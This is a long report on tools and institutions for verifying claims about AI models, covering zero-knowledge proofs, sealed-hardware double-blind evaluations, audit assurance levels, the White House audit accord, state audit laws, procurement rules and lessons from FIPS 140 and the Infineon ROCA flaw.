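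The study concludes that full zero-knowledge auditing suits on-demand audits, where an auditor asks about a particular decision, does not have to be online while the company produces the proof, and may want to check it again months later. For a continuous stream of decisions, the study favors proving a random sample and linking the rest in a chain of hashes. Proving one score in a hundred cut the average time for the logistic regression to about 6 milliseconds per score, but the other ninety-nine had no proof. In older experiments that the study cites, secure hardware added 5% to 113% to computing time, but it requires trusting the chip. The bank's accuracy check fits the on-demand case well because it happens once for each version of the model and no customer is waiting for it.

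Both proof systems have two weaknesses that a bank would have to accept. They depend on a one-time set-up, and anyone who kept its secret values could forge proofs, so the framework records a reference to a set-up ceremony that outsiders could observe. A large quantum computer could also break both systems. In the study's credit example, the bank accepts the quantum risk because the evidence only has to last five to ten years.

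Language models take far more computation to prove, although proving them is quickly getting faster. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) puts zkLLM at about 0.39 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 13 billion parameters. It also lists a newer system from the company Attestable, which proves the output of Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) at 53 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The two figures come from different hardware and security settings, so their exact ratio means little. But 53 tokens per second is faster than most people read, and at that speed computing time would no longer rule out proofs for a chatbot of this size.

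### Proofs of training

Some rules concern how a company made its model, which an accuracy check on the finished model does not cover. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) gives the example of American health insurers, which may set premiums using only five factors, including age, location and tobacco use. A proof that an insurer's model gives correct outputs would not show which data the insurer trained it on, so the insurer has to prove something about the training itself.

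Policharla and six colleagues did this for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, on a 4 GB dataset. The proof took about 4,000 times as much work as the training. According to Liang and colleagues, a later system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters.

Recent systems handle much larger models, but only by proving less.

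| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each step of ordinary training | 10 million | 882 s per step |
| VeriLoRA | Each step of fine-tuning a small add-on | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s per step |
| VFT | Each step of fine-tuning a small add-on | Not reported | 17 to 31 s per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen text | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 s per audit |

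VeriLoRA and VFT use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running the step. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves on a 13-billion-parameter model with inputs of 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics card has. At that rate, proving a short run of 200 steps would take about 18 hours. VFT, from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), combines the proofs of individual steps into a single final proof of about 4 MB, but even at its fastest it would need about two days to prove 10,000 steps. None of the systems in the November survey proves the training of a large language model from scratch.

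Training is harder to prove than an output. An output needs one pass through the model. A training step also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and then an update to the weights. A run can have many thousands of steps, and each starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the prover cannot leave any out.

The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total and fits on an 80 GB card only because the software handles one layer at a time. Proof systems also need exact arithmetic, often on 256-bit numbers, while AI chips get much of their speed from approximate arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

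LoRA avoids part of the computation because the original weights never change. The company can commit to them once and refer back to that commitment at each step, which took about 12 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model regardless of input length. Training from scratch changes nearly every weight at every step, so the company would in effect have to commit to a new model each time.

The zkLLMPoT protocol avoids the problem by proving a committed model's score on text the auditor chose after the commitment, instead of proving the training. The amount of computation therefore does not depend on how long the company trained the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated proving time was 131 seconds, and verification took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on synthetic data and added up the results, so a complete proof would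 take somewhat longer. Despite its name, the protocol would not show that an insurer had kept forbidden data out of its training set. But it would be enough for a bank that uses a language model to score applicants and only has to prove how well the model performs.

### Running the test on sealed hardware

If the bank and the auditor are both willing to trust a chip maker, they can instead run the test inside a sealed processor, where neither sees the other's material.

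OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried this in 2024, in the demonstration Harack cites. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how it worked. Each side first provided a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real version. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code. After that, the software sent the encrypted model and data to a sealed Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud, ran the test, gave the researcher the result and shut the sealed environment down.

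In this tiny pilot, Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own, and the institute used five rows of a public biology dataset. The pilot therefore tested the procedure without putting anyone's secrets at risk. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest writing the test and agreeing to it.

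A larger pilot in 2026 used model weights and test prompts that were actually secret. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts and the testers could not see the weights, according to Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

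*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports two gaps in its test. The design lets each side hide parts of its code as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out. Gemini's code relied on too many proprietary functions for this, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, so the testers had to trust the company whose model they were testing. A bank's auditor might accept a report signed and checked by a large cloud provider with no stake in the result, but would have less reason to accept one signed and checked by the bank.

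The sealed mode slows the chip by less than 5%. As in 2024, the slow part was the human work, which this time included legal agreements as well as code review. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. With those standards, each pair of organisations might not have to negotiate its own procedure.

### Logs and machine-readable records

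Most banks would probably start with something simpler, such as a compliance record that the training software writes automatically. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues produce such a record by adapting OSCAL, a file format that NIST developed for cybersecurity compliance. A compliance officer lists the checks in a file, and a developer adds a few lines to the training script. The software then records each measured value, its threshold and whether the check passed, along with hashes of the data and weights and a list of the software and hardware used.

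On the German credit data, the model passed four of five checks. It failed on age because one group's favourable-outcome rate was 0.286 times another's, below the minimum of 0.50. In its strictest setting, the software would have stopped training at that point. The result is useful to the bank even if no auditor reads the file. The same model easily cleared its accuracy threshold, so a proof of accuracy would not have revealed the age disparity.

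But as with any log a company keeps itself, nothing in the record shows that its entries are true. To confirm that the accuracy was 79.5%, the auditor would have to rerun the test, which requires the model and the data. The format could still help with stronger evidence, because the bank must state the measure and the threshold, which a proof system needs, along with the reason for choosing them.

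There is an intermediate option for training. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), Xia, Xu and Wang have the company commit to a record of every training step and save the full state of the run at intervals. Once the company has sealed these records, the auditor picks some steps at random and repeats them. If a run has *N* steps, *k* of them are false and the auditor checks *s*, the chance of picking at least one false step is

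1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the auditor has a 5% chance of catching one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. These odds are poor if a single bad step can do serious harm.

The researchers tried to improve on random checking by checking more of the steps with unusual reported values. For the same chance of picking a false step, this cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the company had changed the learning rate. When the company had skipped updates, the reported values looked normal and the audit took 38% longer than random checking. Replay saves the auditor from repeating the whole run, but it requires access to the model and the training data, so it doesn't help a bank that wants to keep both secret.

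### What the legal wording leaves open

The AI Act also requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", but there is no agreed formula for this. The bank could prove that the share of women in its data is within two percentage points of their share of the national population. It could instead compare its data with all loan applicants or with its existing customers. Each comparison gives a different statement to prove, and a bank left to choose would probably pick one that it passes. The bank also doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and no proof can fill that gap in its data.

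Policharla expects regulators and auditors to specify the questions, after which a company can prove the answers. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add fields in which a company must justify each threshold and refer to any consultation behind it. But their own gender check uses a threshold of 0.80 from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, although they are testing a credit model against European rules. They also report the ratio between men and women in the same example as 0.818 in the results table, which passes, and as 0.787 in the text, which would fail. Even a simple ratio needs an exact definition before a pass is meaningful, and a proof would certify whichever version the bank had written down. European standards could eventually supply such definitions.

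The swapped-model problem also remains, because a proof about one model doesn't show that the bank uses it. *Show Me You Comply* calls this the deployment integrity gap and compares it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test conditions. Attestation can help close the gap. For example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* reports that Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. But Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that sealing one component does not protect the rest of a system. A bank could run the approved model in a sealed processor and then let another program change the score.

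Random checks on real decisions would catch much of this. Suppose the bank used an unapproved model for 5% of applicants. An auditor who picked 60 past decisions at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one made with the unapproved model, and the bank could not prove that the approved model had produced that score unless the two models happened to agree. At ZKMLOps speeds, 60 proofs would take less than a minute. The auditor would need a full list of decisions, but a bank's decisions leave loan accounts and rejection letters that are hard to hide. An AI company may have no such independent record of its model's answers.

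The hardest thing to prove is that there were no other runs. Suppose the bank's model is really 69% accurate. On 1,000 random records, it would still reach 70% by luck about a quarter of the time. If the bank could make ten independent attempts and show the auditor only the best, it would pass about 95% of the time, and the proof would still be valid. Trask and colleagues cite research which found that one leading AI company did something similar, testing 27 private versions of its models on a popular public ranking site and then publishing the best result.

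An auditor can prevent this trick by issuing every test itself and counting the attempts. But that doesn't solve the completeness problem, because the auditor cannot count training runs on machines it doesn't know about.

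## Outside auditors as customers for verification tools

Auditors who spend months inside an AI company can look for hidden training runs, for example by asking how the company used all its computing power. They also have to sign the result, so they have a reason to want evidence they can check. If laws or pledges commit every large AI developer to a yearly audit, the makers of verification tools might gain regular customers.

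Either the developer or the auditor may buy verification tools for an audit. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The developer mainly wants to protect its secrets, so it may buy tools that let the auditor examine a model without copying it. The auditor may buy software to test models, read logs or detect a swapped model, and recover the cost through its fee. Because the auditor wants to avoid signing something false, it has the stronger reason to pay for tools that work even if the developer is dishonest.

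### Audits, evaluations and certifications

People use the word "audit" for several services. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an *evaluation* as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or of the organisation that runs it. *Verification* checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. In an *audit*, which can include both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that others can rely on what the organisation says or know that it meets a standard.

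A *certification* is a statement that a product or organisation met a published standard, usually for a fixed period. Customers often see only the certificate, not the findings behind it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a recent example from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the company AIUC. They pair a SOC 2 examination, a common report on a firm's security controls, with a certification for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter.

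Suppose a developer says it tests each model for hacking ability and holds back any model that scores too high. An evaluator would run a hacking test. An auditor would check whether the developer ran its own test as described and whether managers held back the model if it scored too high. A certifier would compare the developer's procedures with a published list of requirements. Technical proof is best suited to checking that the developer ran its test as described, though the test itself may be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure.

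Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an *abstraction error*. A developer might have a well-controlled public product and a riskier internal model with wider permissions. It might also keep the same model but change its standing instructions, filters or access to outside tools, which a hash of the weights alone would not reveal.

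### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an audit. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. He now works at AVERI, which tested Gemini in Google's double-blind pilot. Several other authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The estimates below date from January 2026.

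| Level | Length and access | What it can miss | When it might be ready | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access to versions of one system and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already possible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with partial access to model internals, samples of logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
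| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models, training data, processes and staff | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised chip supply chains | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

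At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, try to break the system's safeguards and interview key staff. They can find serious problems that standard tests expose, or a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents. They rely on the company for most other facts. The material they receive includes "attestations about training processes", which are written statements, not signed reports from a chip. They would typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

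At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the records of its release decisions and ask staff how those decisions really happen. These checks can reveal that a company was careless or reported only its best results. Auditors also compare a statistical signature of the model they examined with the model customers use, to check that the company hasn't swapped it. This is similar to the sampling test described earlier and needs no cryptography. AAL-2 auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

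Cryptographic records first appear at AAL-3. The auditor continuously monitors models and chips, and receives detailed logs and an account of the company's computing use, with cryptographic evidence of where the records came from, such as a "proof of training". This is the first level that seriously addresses completeness, since the auditor tries to match the company's total computing power to known work. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example conclusion that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Even so, when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on AAL-3.

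AAL-4, the audit level meant to provide "very high assurance", adds tamper-evident logs across all of a company's infrastructure and attestation from its hardware. Auditors would also destroy sample chips to look for tampering, arrive unannounced, attack their own verification tools and pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing has no settled idea of very high assurance, so they developed one to connect auditing with arms control. They expect such audits may be necessary to verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards, although domestic regulators might eventually want them too.

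The dates for the top two levels assume large investments starting soon after January 2026. Early 2027 now looks optimistic for AAL-3 if it requires a full proof of training, given the limits of current proof systems. Replaying a sample of training steps is more realistic. The costs are also guesses, made "with very high uncertainty". *Frontier AI Auditing* gives one figure for both AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year, which seems low for an audit with multiple teams, surprise inspections and the destruction of expensive chips.

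The recommended levels matter more to toolmakers than the most ambitious ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A developer could follow this advice without buying any cryptographic records.

Outside audits might still create demand for sealed hardware. AAL-2 depends on better ways to protect intellectual property, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments in which the developer can't watch the tests and the auditor can't take the model. Developers that fear leaks have a reason to pay for this, as Google's participation in the double-blind pilot suggests. But they can also protect their secrets by bringing auditors to their offices and giving them monitored laptops, which Brundage and colleagues also suggest.

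The proposal for AAL-3 and AAL-4 includes a research programme to make them feasible, to be funded by philanthropists, governments and AI companies. If the people who designed these levels expect to need grants before anyone can sell a high-level audit, ordinary audit fees probably won't pay for the initial research.

### What the White House accord asks auditors to do

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that commits them to outside audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum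 internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord gives auditors up to six wealthy clients within weeks, but it has little force. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. It isn't legally binding and doesn't name any auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). A company that misses a deadline therefore breaks a public promise to the president but faces no legal penalty under the accord. The companies also haven't committed to a date by which the auditors must finish.

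The auditors' scope is vague. Desai writes that the accord asks for "outside auditors or evaluators" to assess whether a company's internal controls work. By the definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors and evaluators could provide very different services, and a company might try to satisfy the accord with a few weeks of testing at AAL-1. Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for the controls, so the first auditors may sign contracts before they know the standards they will audit against.

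The short deadline also means that an auditor starting work in January 2027 will have to use tools that already exist. The first contracts could still influence later purchases if the auditors ask for evidence that the companies can't produce, such as a reliable account of their computing use.

### What state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Illinois became the first state to require such an audit when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains.

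From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require some AI companies to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, requires that auditors have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones. The developer can require auditors to read these materials on site and forbid them to take notes or make copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The audit report must describe any material deviations from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's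 methods and carry the lead auditor's signature.

These rules require more than AAL-1 in some respects, since the auditor has to examine the company's governance and not just one system. However, they don't require the auditor to repeat the company's tests, confirm which model customers are using, or account for the company's chips. An auditor could probably comply through documents and interviews. The closest the bill comes to technical evidence is a requirement that developers publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A computer could use these summaries to compare companies' claims, but not to check whether the claims are true.

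Redactions create a small use for cryptography. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the full version. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. If it published a hash of that version on the day it received the report, a court could later confirm that the developer hadn't altered its copy. The bill does not require such a hash, although publishing one would cost almost nothing.

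The penalties are modest for companies of this size. A company that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first fine could be smaller than the price of an AAL-2 audit, although the company would have to explain the missing audit to its customers.

Legal advice may discourage developers from keeping very detailed records. The law firm Cooley warns that audit findings could guide regulators to a company's weaknesses or become evidence in court, and it advises developers to review how legal privilege applies to the process. A log that nobody can alter helps a company show that it behaved well, but it also preserves evidence of any misconduct. Companies that are unsure what their logs would show might therefore prefer an auditor's carefully worded summary.

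More audit duties may follow. A draft federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a subtitle on independent verification. According to DLA Piper, the bill would require large developers to hire verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

### Who counts as a qualified auditor

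Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company finances, but nobody has settled on standards for auditing frontier AI. Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Financial auditors know how to test internal controls and handle conflicts of interest, and AI evaluators know how models fail, but few firms are strong at both.

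Audit firms make the same complaint about the White House accord. Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, writes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise through audits of completely different quality, and an auditor might even judge controls it had helped design. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless competitors.

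Both firms would benefit from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and strict entry requirements tend to favour established firms over new ones. But the gap they describe is real, and it affects toolmakers too. If any firm can call itself an auditor and any report is accepted, an auditor that insists on expensive evidence will lose clients to one that doesn't.

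California has taken a first step with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct an audit that the law covers without registering. Auditors must not have interests that would impair their objectivity, and their reports must include a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. Legislators weakened an earlier version that barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

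Registration alone is weak evidence that an auditor understands AI. The other law, SB 813, goes further by letting the state designate expert "independent verification organisations", which must show relevant expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. But the scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gave the state until January 2028 to write the application requirements.

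Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system. An accreditation programme would grade auditors and recognise their specialities, and auditors who did poor work would lose their accreditation. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues assume that accredited organisations do the work even at AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, so reaching that goal depends partly on an accreditation programme that does not yet exist.

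An overseer could create more demand for verification tools than current audit laws do. It could forbid auditors from stating that a company had no undisclosed training runs unless they had checked its computing records by an approved method. Every auditor that wanted to make the statement would then need a tool for the check, and competitors couldn't underbid it by skipping the check. But the overseer could just as easily approve methods that rely on interviews and signed statements, especially if technical tools remained expensive.

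### How large the market is

AI assurance already appears to be a substantial business. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published in November 2024, the UK government estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain and generated about £1.01 billion. Only 84 of them specialised in it. These figures predate the Illinois law and the White House accord, so they don't include any demand either has created.

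The government's figures are also a poor measure of demand for technical proof. They count risk assessments and bias audits as "assurance" along with technical testing, and the headline total has no separate figure for cryptographic or hardware-based evidence, which is probably a tiny part of it. A British firm that checks a recruitment tool for bias has little reason to use a zero-knowledge proof at the technology's current price and speed.

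The AAL estimates give a better idea of what frontier audits might be worth. If all six companies in the accord bought one AAL-1 audit a year, they would spend a total of $1.8 million to $3.6 million. At AAL-2 they would spend at least $6 million, most of it on skilled people's time. If auditors spent a tenth of that $6 million on tools (a guess, since nobody has published a breakdown), the toolmakers would share about $600,000 a year, enough for only a few engineers.

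At AAL-3, the six companies would each spend $3 million to $5 million a year, or $18 million to $30 million in total, and much more of it would go to monitoring and cryptographic records. That would roughly match or exceed Milton's upper estimate for all treaty-oriented research to date. But neither the accord nor any state law requires an audit at that level.

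## Government purchasing rules as a source of demand

A purchasing rule binds only companies that want the government's business, while the AI Act applies to anyone who sells a covered system in the EU. But the government can specify exactly what it wants in a contract without passing a law. For example, a single clause could require every answer an agency receives to come with a signed chip report showing the hash of the tested model. Any company that wanted the contract would then have to build or buy attestation.

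Purchasing rules can also change quickly. In December 2025, the White House budget office gave federal agencies three months to add new AI terms to their purchasing policies, whereas the first harmonised standard under the AI Act took more than three years. But these rules can be short-lived. According to the Department of Energy (2026), two budget office memos on AI from April 2025 replaced those of the previous administration, and the December memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. If a toolmaker spends 18 months building a product around one memo, that memo may have lapsed by the time the product is ready.

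### What buyers ask AI vendors to show

The December memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out a presidential order that agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way to report outputs that break the rules. They can also ask how the developer trained the model, what standing instructions it gave the model, and how the model scored on bias tests. All of this is documentation, and most of it comes from the developer. The memo doesn't mention attestation or cryptographic proof.

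Technical proof could help with two problems described in the memo. The memo advises agencies to avoid making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep hidden. Agencies also often buy AI through resellers, and Vought acknowledges that what an agency can learn then depends on the "willingness" of the original developer to cooperate. A reseller could pass on a signed chip report that the agency could check without trusting the reseller, but the memo doesn't tell agencies to ask for one.

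The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, proposed more detailed terms in March 2026. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agency could request "existing commercial documentation or disclosures sufficient to demonstrate compliance". The word "existing" suggests that vendors could mostly use documents they already had. A vendor would have to keep the government's data in agreed places, log any human access to it, and delete it when the contract ended, certifying the deletion in writing. Sealed hardware could supply evidence about access, but the draft didn't require it.

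The strongest check in the March draft would let the agency test the system its staff actually used, at any time, with its own benchmarks and without showing the vendor the questions. The vendor would also have to make reasonable efforts to offer a new major version for 30 days of evaluation before retiring the old one. These terms address part of the swapped-model problem, because repeated secret tests might reveal a change that the vendor hadn't announced. They would create some demand for testing software, but none for cryptography.

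GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. According to PilieroMazza, a law firm, it covers only contracts in which a language model processes government data, but it gives vendors under those contracts more detailed and more enforceable duties. The duties would also pass down the supply chain to model developers that have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). GSA's notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), asked for comments by 3 August before any further action, so the revised draft was not yet binding.

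European buyers have also relied on written evidence. The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, are voluntary templates. The version for high-risk systems turns the AI Act's duties on documentation, logging and risk management into contract terms. Britain's Procurement Policy Note 017, from the same year, suggests that buyers ask bidders whether and how they use AI, and bidders answer in writing. Neither the clauses nor the note requires attestation or cryptographic proof.

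Gervais Ducouret and Iranfar (2025), in *From regulation to innovation*, describe a more demanding market, in which government purchasing teams now demand conformity assessments upfront. One runs a consultancy and the other works for a certifier, and they offer no data on how often this happens. For language models, at least, the American memo calls for a model card.

### The precedent of tested cryptography

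American agencies have bought cryptography under a much stricter rule for decades. FIPS 140 is a federal standard for *cryptographic modules*, the chips, devices or software libraries that encrypt data, sign it and generate keys. If an agency needs cryptography to protect its information, it must use a module that has passed testing. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted any other way as unprotected plain text. A vendor's signed statement can't replace the test, so this is the clearest case of a purchasing rule that created paying customers for technical evidence.

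The vendor pays for the process and hires an accredited private laboratory, which reviews the design documents and source code, checks how the module generates random numbers and tests whether its algorithms give the right outputs. The laboratory then sends a report to a joint American and Canadian programme, whose reviewers raise questions and, once satisfied, issue a certificate that normally lasts five years. NIST charges $16,000 for a full review at the lowest of four security levels and $19,000 at the highest, plus up to $4,000 if a report needs extra work. The laboratory and consultants cost far more. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the total can easily reach $200,000 or more.

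Vendors have put thousands of products through this process. hackidle's *NIST CMVP API*, an unofficial copy of the government data, listed 1,084 active modules and 4,147 historical ones in April 2026. The active number has probably fallen since, because certificates under an older version of the standard were due to become historical in September. If each active module had cost $200,000 to validate, vendors would have spent about $217 million, more than ten times Milton's upper estimate for all treaty-oriented verification research. This figure is crude because many certificates cover updates that cost less. It also includes spending on testing and paperwork, which doesn't necessarily make the cryptography stronger.

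Validation has also been slow. A module for Amazon's cloud servers took 377 days to get from the government's queue to the final stage, including 329 days waiting for a review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. sec-certs also lists an Intel module that took 341 days. Neither figure includes the laboratory's earlier work. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues), NIST staff and their partners acknowledge that reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases.

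The queue has shortened considerably this year, from 331 modules in process in the April data to 181 on 30 November in NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Only 13 of the 172 modules named in the list were waiting for a review to begin. NIST is automating parts of the work, but it has also reduced checking. Lawlor (2025) said in a talk for the testing laboratory Lightship Security that the programme planned to shorten the queue through "focused reviews" of some modules. NIST had earlier issued two-year interim certificates after less rigorous reviews, and atsec, another laboratory, said in *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024) that this gave reduced assurance.

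A year's wait would be worse for AI than for encryption, because a company may replace a model before the tests are finished. With attestation, a laboratory could validate the chip and software that produce signed reports, and the agency could then use those reports to identify each new model. Each model would still need its own safety tests, but the laboratory wouldn't have to repeat the slow hardware examination.

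Even under FIPS 140, agencies rely on documents to confirm that a product contains a validated module. NIST's *Validated Modules* advises them to get a signed letter from the vendor saying so, and then to compare the version with the one on the certificate. An agency that doesn't check could buy a product containing an untested version. NIST also warns that the standard doesn't assess a module's supply chain or the reliability of its supplier.

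### The flaw in Infineon's certified chips

In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found a flaw in a certified product, the software that the German chip maker Infineon supplied with its security chips. The software generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and it is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from that product. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to work out.

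An attacker needed only the public key and some rented computing power. Breaking a 1,024-bit key cost about $40 to $80, and breaking a 2,048-bit key cost $20,000 to $40,000. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or even a thousand times higher. Estonia, which used the chips in its national identity cards, blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), and officials reported no evidence of identity theft.

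The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. Some were trusted platform modules, chips that help a computer check the software it starts and can sign attestation reports. A buyer who relied on the certificate would have had no reason to doubt a report forged with such a chip's key.

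Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at an accredited laboratory, explains in *SoK* that a Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, tested against a list of requirements, and doesn't guarantee that the product is free of vulnerabilities. The vendor also decides which parts of the product to submit, so a certificate can leave out the features that customers use most. Testing does catch some false claims, such as a list of twelve encryption options for a device that offers only nine. But Infineon's weak keys encrypted and signed data normally, so a functional test would not have revealed the weakness.

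The way vendors pay for certification may also have weakened it. Patel cites economists who blame letting the vendor choose and pay the laboratory, which creates the same conflict of interest that affects AI auditors. SC Magazine UK's *ROCA the role of key generation and decrypting of private keys* (2017) complained that vendors routinely pressed laboratories to work faster. Neither source shows that either problem caused the laboratories to miss Infineon's flaw, though a laboratory under pressure has little reason to look for problems outside the required tests.

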